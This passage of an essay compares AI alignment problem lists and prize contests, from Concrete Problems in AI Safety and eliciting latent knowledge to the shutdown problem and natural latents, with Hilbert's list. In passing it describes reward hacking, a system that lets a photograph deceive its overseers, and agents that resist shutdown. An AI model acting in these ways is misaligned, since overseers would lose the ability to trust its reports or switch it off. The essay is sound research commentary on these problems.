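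But a list can change what people work on long before anyone solves its problems, and by that measure the early years of Hilbert's list look quite different. Within eight years, mathematicians in France, Germany and Austria-Hungary had published serious work on its problems, and several of them had never studied with Hilbert. In Italy, Alessandro Padoa wrote about the 2nd problem almost at once, though partly because Italian logicians thought they had already solved it. Some of this work would have happened anyway. Poincaré, for example, had been interested in the subject of the 22nd problem since the 1880s. Still, Bernstein is a clear example of an outsider who took up one of Hilbert's problems and made progress on it, and the embedded agency list has no equally clear example.

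MIRI's researchers also expect to have less time than Hilbert did. Bourgon reports that most of them took part in a poll in autumn 2023 about when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would arrive. The median answer was nine years, or 2032. If the embedded agency problems take as long as the median solved problem on Hilbert's list, they will be solved in about 2077.

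## Alignment problem lists with sharper statements, judges or prizes

Several other lists and contests in AI alignment have had features that the embedded agency list lacks. One came with experiments, two came with judges and prize money, and two researchers offered a bounty for proving an exact conjecture. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of which features matter, because the problems also differ in difficulty and in how many people had heard of them.

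### Experiments instead of definitions

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, two years before the embedded agency list. They wrote it for machine-learning researchers and illustrated its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (side effects), or switch off its camera so it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might need more feedback than people have time to give (scalable oversight). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office into a factory where they do harm (distributional shift).

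Amodei and colleagues didn't define success exactly for these problems, but they proposed experiments for each. For side effects, they suggested a small simulated world in which an agent has to move a block past obstacles such as vases, with a reward that takes no account of the vases. The layout would change every time so that the agent couldn't memorise it. For scalable oversight, they suggested training an agent on video games while showing it the score only occasionally. They set no pass mark and offered no prize, but they described the experiments specifically enough that a graduate student could build them.

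In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of tiny grid worlds covering most of the five problems. Each world had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden score for how well it behaved. Two standard learning agents did badly on the hidden scores. That year Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six authors, helped train simulated robots using people's judgements of which of two short clips looked better. AI companies later used the same method to train chatbots.

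All five problems remain. The camera problem appears again ten years later in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where Christiano writes that developers will probably train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions in order to succeed at a task, or to appear to. The 2016 list started a good deal of work without exact statements, judges or money. But an agent that leaves every vase standing in a grid world may still do damage elsewhere, and the list contains no rule for getting from success in the grid world to safety outside it.

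### A diamond in a vault

At the end of 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded that year, published the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train an AI system to answer truthfully about what it has predicted. ARC illustrated the problem with a system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the cameras will show, and it picks a plan that ends with the diamond apparently in place. But a thief could hang a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera. The system's internal prediction might then represent both the theft and the photograph, while the people watching would see only a diamond.

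The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that answers questions, and train it on cases where people already know the right answers. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. One reads the answer off the internal prediction, and the other gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases nobody can check the answers.

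ARC tested ideas with a game in which a builder describes a training method, a breaker describes a possible situation in which the method produces the wrong reporter, and the builder tries again. In January 2022 ARC opened the game to the public, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that survived the counterexamples in its report. ARC received 197 proposals in about six weeks and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

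That is about twenty times as many entries as the AI Alignment Prize attracted in its last round. The money must have helped, but so did the story, because a newcomer could read how earlier ideas had failed and try to do better. That is much harder to do with logical updatelessness.

Nobody solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. ARC had counterexamples even to the winning entries, so it was paying for proposals that made counterexamples harder to find. ARC also both looked for counterexamples and judged whether they counted. A counterexample only had to be a possible scenario in which the proposal failed, so the test was demanding, but outsiders couldn't apply it without knowing which scenarios ARC would accept. In August 2026 Anthropic still cited eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

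### The shutdown button

Corrigibility, one of the ten problems on the embedded agency list, has had something close to its own contest. In November 2022 AI Alignment Awards, with money from Open Philanthropy, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 for work on the shutdown problem. It also ran a contest on AI systems that learn a goal other than the intended one.

The shutdown problem, from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and two others, concerns an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise do its job well. This problem is narrower than corrigibility as the embedded agency list states it.

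The final judges, Soares, Wentworth and Ngo, assessed each entry's quality without applying a fixed test. The two contests together drew more than a hundred entries. Several won prizes, but none was a full solution.

The entry with the most lasting influence came from Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to stop people pressing the shutdown button, and one that prefers to stop will try to get it pressed. So you want an agent that has no preference between stopping sooner and stopping later. Ordinary indifference is not enough, because a small improvement to one option turns it into a preference. Suppose the agent collects coins and is indifferent between stopping today with five coins and stopping tomorrow with five. It prefers six coins tomorrow to five tomorrow, so by the usual rules of rational choice it must also prefer six tomorrow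 to five today, which gives it a reason to keep people from pressing the button today.

Thornley proposed dropping the rule that an agent must be able to rank any two options. His agent has no preference between stopping today and stopping tomorrow, and adding a coin to one option doesn't create one. Similarly, people torn between law and music often won't choose law just because the salary has gone up by a dollar. The agent would compare outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in each.

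Wentworth, one of the judges, was sceptical of incomplete preferences in general. He and David Lorell argued in June 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing to fill them, and that it then behaves as if it had no gaps. Thornley disagrees. In 2024 he and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long to run. The demonstration was small, and the problem remains open. But the rule that Thornley drops is a standard axiom of decision theory, so people can assess his proposal without knowing about AI Alignment Awards.

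### An exact stand-in for an informal hope

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) next well-known problem was much more exact. ARC wants to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, and critics doubt that such explanations always exist. To make the disagreement definite, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, you would expect somebody could explain why.

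ARC's version concerns reversible circuits. Such a circuit turns each string of 3*n* zeros and ones into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence, which ARC calls P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

It is easy to see why this would be surprising. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these would have a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so you would expect about 2ⁿ such cases. The probability of none at all is roughly

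(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With *n* = 10, you would expect 1,024 cases, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have the property, though. One that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones, which anyone can see by looking at the circuit.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program, which reads a circuit together with a hint, such that:

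- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short hint makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint serves as the explanation. If the statement required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false, and so does ARC. With 99%, the program's task is much easier, because it only needs to detect some structure that a random circuit would almost never have.

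ARC rejected several earlier versions, which shows why exact statements are useful. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A checker could handle these without any hint by trying a few random inputs, so the statement had nothing to do with explanations. Another concerned networks with far too many triangles. According to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that version was true, but for an uninteresting reason. Neither problem would have required a change to an informal principle.

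The conjecture has no prize and needs no judge, since any theoretical computer scientist can understand the statement. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025), an early follow-up, proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. But no proof or refutation of the original conjecture seems to have appeared.

If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects it to be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, and so impossible to prove from them, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Researchers might still find a particular checker that seems to work. A refutation would be more informative, and ARC says it might then change its research direction. ARC also warns that its wording could be wrong in some way it hasn't noticed, in which case researchers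 would learn little about neural networks from the answer.

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets, and even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the riskier one. The first bet is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and he gives this less than even odds. The conjecture covers only whether short hints exist, so proving it would not show how hard they are to find.

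The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved closer to the second bet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later principle about estimating what a network does from its internal workings instead of by running it on many samples. ARC has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for networks with random weights.

### A theorem for $500

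Wentworth's work on abstraction, which is close to multi-level modelling, has led to an exact conjecture about natural latents. In April 2025 he and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. Natural latents are their term for variables that summarise what two sets of observations have in common.

Suppose you roll a loaded die 500 times and then another 500 times. The two sets are related because both depend on how the die is loaded. Once you know its exact bias, the first set doesn't help you predict the second. You can estimate the bias about as well from either set alone as from both together.

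In general, let X and Y be the two sets of observations and let Λ be the summary. Write I(A;B|C) for the amount A tells you about B once you know C, and H(A|B) for how uncertain you still are about A once you know B. Λ is a *stochastic* natural latent, with error ε, if none of these three quantities is greater than ε:

- I(X;Y|Λ)
- I(Λ;Y|X)
- I(Λ;X|Y)

A *deterministic* natural latent must meet stricter conditions in place of the last two. H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) must each be at most ε, so either set of observations nearly determines Λ.

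The exact bias of the die fails the stricter test, since 500 rolls won't determine its tenth decimal place. If you round the bias too finely, the rolls still don't determine the rounded value, and if you round too coarsely, the discarded information still links the two sets. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger than the stochastic one's. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and reserved judgement on anything much worse. They wanted the result because deterministic latents are easier to reason with and give better guarantees that two agents with different models of the world share a concept.

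In August 2025 they announced that they had proved the conjecture themselves, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They said the problem had held up their research for months and the proof had brought new insights. According to the introduction to *Natural Latents* (September 2025), they also rewrote an older paper to use the result.

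Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, and when it closed they studied the proof instead. As they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours. They spent several more days checking this, and with Lorell's help found cases where the step's error was unbounded. They then tried to prove the conjecture themselves and failed, although in their computer searches the deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They thought an automated theorem prover might find a proof in a year or two.

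After seven months, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, following about a month of experiments with the strongest available language models. The proof showed that the total deterministic error need never exceed 1,771 times the total stochastic error. He declined to write the argument out in prose because he thought it was too ugly.

Readers then used their own models to lower the upper bound on the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually below 7. Others found an example showing that the constant must be greater than 2, so the searches that had stopped at 1.82 had missed the worst cases. Someone else proved a version for any number of variables.

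AI also refuted a stronger version that one reader would have preferred, in which the deterministic latent had to be at least as good as the stochastic one on the first condition and only the other two errors could grow. Claude Opus 5 found a simple counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. Let the stochastic latent reveal X with a small probability λ and otherwise be blank. This slightly reduces the link between X and Y, and adds an error proportional to λ. A deterministic latent can't be blank only some of the time. One that is always blank falls slightly short on the first condition, and the next best option has 1/λ times the error of the stochastic latent, a ratio that grows without limit as λ shrinks. The reader agreed that the stronger version was false.

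As with any Lean proof, people still had to check that it proved the right statement. One checker had written a separate formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's post appeared, and could derive that version from Lorell's theorem with a little extra code, so the two had independently understood the conjecture in the same way.

It is less clear whether the theorem helped. Wentworth and Lorell can now rely on deterministic latents, as they had hoped to in 2025, and the constant is small enough to be useful. But the proof has explained little so far, whereas people found the 2025 proof illuminating even though it was false. Lorell expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to be more revealing, because a loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with why the result holds.

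The $500 prize seems to have hardly mattered. No outsider won it, and the people who eventually settled the question were mostly working for fun or for their own research.

### Questions with grants attached

The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from the safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. The institute sketches such an argument for a promising method, looks for gaps in it, and tries to turn each gap into a well-defined question in an established field such as theoretical computer science. It then offers funding, before anything has been solved, to experts in that field who don't yet work on alignment. This might well give an alignment problem a community outside alignment that can judge the answer, which the embedded agency problems mostly lack.

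The published questions are less uniform than the plan suggests. Some of those in *Learning Theory*, part of the agenda for UK AISI's Alignment Project grant programme, are close to exact. One is whether you can put an upper limit on how fast a model loses its safety constraints during further training. Another is whether some learning rate guarantees that two AI systems trained to debate each other will end up in a state where honesty is the best strategy. Other questions could occupy a department for decades, such as what the randomness in training contributes, or how to map the different kinds of solution that training can reach. Hilbert's list also mixed precise problems with broad ones.

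The Alignment Project has about £30 million and made its first grants in February 2026, to some 60 projects. It is too early to say what they will produce. Grant panels judge plans and people, so they can pay a researcher for a good attempt at a question that has no agreed answer. That makes grants more suitable than prizes for research programmes. However, other people can't tell from a grant whether the problem has been solved.

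### Hydrologists choose 23 problems

Hilbert chose his problems himself, with advice from two friends. In 2019, hydrologists, who study how water moves over and through the land, published a list modelled on his but chosen by a large group. Günter Blöschl of the Vienna University of Technology led the effort for the International Association of Hydrological Sciences, and the resulting paper, *Twenty-three unsolved problems in hydrology*, has about 230 authors.

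The organisers invited suggestions online from late 2017 and asked for questions specific enough to give some hope of a solution. Participants at two workshops then merged, ranked and discarded the suggestions until 23 were left, a number chosen as a tribute to Hilbert.

The questions are broad. One asks how periods with many floods or droughts arise and whether they are changing. Another asks what laws govern water at the scale of a river catchment and how those laws change with scale. The last asks about the role of water in migration, cities and the history of civilisations. None of the questions has a success criterion, and almost all of them are research programmes by the standard used here for Hilbert's problems.

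Blöschl and his co-authors also noticed that the participants preferred to continue existing lines of research and proposed few radical departures. You would expect this from a vote, because a question that few participants understand won't get enough support, however good it is. Hilbert didn't need votes, so he could include the 3rd problem, on cutting up tetrahedra, simply because he liked it.

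Hydrologists have cited the paper many hundreds of times, often to show that their topic is on the list. The association has also begun another research programme, for 2023 to 2032, which covers some of the same topics. As with the embedded agency list, it is hard to find anyone who changed direction because of the paper. The list is probably better understood as a description of what hydrologists already cared about, useful for grant applications. Recognition from a whole community didn't make the questions sharper, and consulting that community may have made them vaguer.

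### The lists compared

| List or contest | Statement | Success criterion | Judge | Reward | Entries | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems (2016) | Informal, with experiments | None fixed | None | None | No formal entries, but many papers | New test environments; all five problems open |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | Informal, with a detailed story | Survive known counterexamples | ARC | $274,000 paid | 197 | 32 prizes, no solution |
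| Shutdown problem (2022–23) | List of required behaviours | Quality in the judges' opinion | Three alignment researchers | Up to $100,000 advertised | Over 100, with the companion contest | Several prizes, no full solution |
| No-coincidence conjecture (2025) | Exact | Proof or refutation | Any theoretical computer scientist | None | A few follow-up results | Open |
| Natural latents (2025) | Exact, apart from the size of the constant | Proof with a small constant | Wentworth and Lorell, later Lean | $500 | Several attempts | Proved with AI |
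| Alignment Project (2025) | Mixed | Differs by question | Grant panel, in advance | About £30 million | About 60 projects funded at first | Too early to tell |
| Hydrology (2019) | Broad questions | None | None | None | No formal entries | Much cited, no clear solutions |

Prize money and a named judge quickly attracted many entries, but no solution to an informal problem. The 2016 list, which offered only suggestions for experiments, was at least as effective at getting people to work. The only problem in the table that anyone has clearly solved had an exact statement. But it was also by far the smallest, and the no-coincidence conjecture is exact and still open, so exactness alone can't explain why that problem was solved.

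The contests that went best all gave people a way to find out that an idea had failed. Entrants could check a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge against ARC's published counterexamples, and researchers could see whether an agent in a grid world broke a vase. Such tests don't require an exact definition of success. A few problems on the embedded agency list, such as the five-and-ten problem, have a test like this, but most don't.

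### Exact statements and AI

AI has changed what an exact statement is worth. In theoretical computer science, according to the cryptographer Prabhanjan Ananth, people who hear of an open problem now begin by checking whether GPT can solve it. Scientific American quotes him in a report on two groups that reached nearly the same result at almost the same time with the help of the same model. The argument for alignment researchers goes roughly like this:

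1. AI systems can now prove or refute many exact statements that have defeated specialists. In 2026, for example, one disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
2. A proof assistant can check the result, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.
3. There are few exact statements about alignment for them to work on.
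4. So anyone who turns an informal alignment problem into an exact one gets far more for the effort than in 2018.

Natural latents are the best evidence for this. One person with good models solved, within a month, a problem that its authors and at least two other serious researchers had failed to solve. Lean was essential. Another researcher had spent about two weeks trying to get a proof of the same conjecture from Claude Fable, and gave up after the model had found and repaired flaws in its own argument dozens of times. Without a formal check, the researcher couldn't know how much of the argument was valid.

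Resolution, the new organisation that Demski and Garrabrant have joined, is built largely on this argument. Its founders, who include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, think that theory makes more automation possible because it gives researchers a second way to screen out false progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In an interview summarised by Reed, Irving adds that theoretical results can be useful well short of a proof of safety. For example, they might show that one family of training methods works and another runs into a particular obstacle. Christiano makes a similar case for ARC. He thinks there is a good chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if its bet has failed, because the bet is specific and can fail.

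The objection to such lists is that they will draw effort towards whatever is easy to state. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what the theorem implies for a real system is fuzzy. They argue that alignment has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks. People can't observe in advance whether a model will misbehave once it is deployed, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and judge how much the substitutes show.

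There are already signs of a pull toward problems that are easy to check. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, each search the literature, then propose and test remedies for one known failure, such as deception. Anthropic chose failures that have objective benchmarks and left out harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, partly for safety, because an automated researcher's errors could pass unnoticed on a task that people can't judge well. This choice is sensible for any one project, but if everyone makes it, the problems that are hardest to check will get the least help from AI.

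The work on natural latents shows, on a smaller scale, the pull of a hard, enjoyable puzzle with a score attached. One contributor admitted spending a great many tokens on the problem while doubting that it was particularly important to the wider research programme. But they had spent little of their own time on it, which weakens the objection. Working on the wrong theorem can take a year of a mathematician's time, while a model can do it over a weekend and the main loss is money, unless people start to mistake the falling constant for progress on the original question.

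When models can produce proofs quickly, it also becomes easier to discover that a definition is bad. ARC found the defects in its earlier conjectures by hand, whereas Claude refuted the stronger claim about natural latents in a single comment. A researcher can now write several candidate definitions, ask a model what follows from each, and discard those with absurd consequences. This reduces the risk of formalising too soon, but only where people agree on which consequences are absurd.

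The argument seems right about exact statements but weaker as advice about what to work on. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, a recent overview, looks for missed chances to formalise alignment problems and includes some Lean code. More work of this kind would be useful, but writing a statement in Lean doesn't make it a good statement of the problem. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

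Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money will pay for both researchers and AI.

Logical uncertainty is the problem on the embedded agency list closest to ready for this treatment, because a researcher could ask a model which of logical induction's guarantees a fast algorithm can keep. For logical counterfactuals, a person would first have to find a statement worth proving, and Resolution says that the best human researchers are still better than AI at that.
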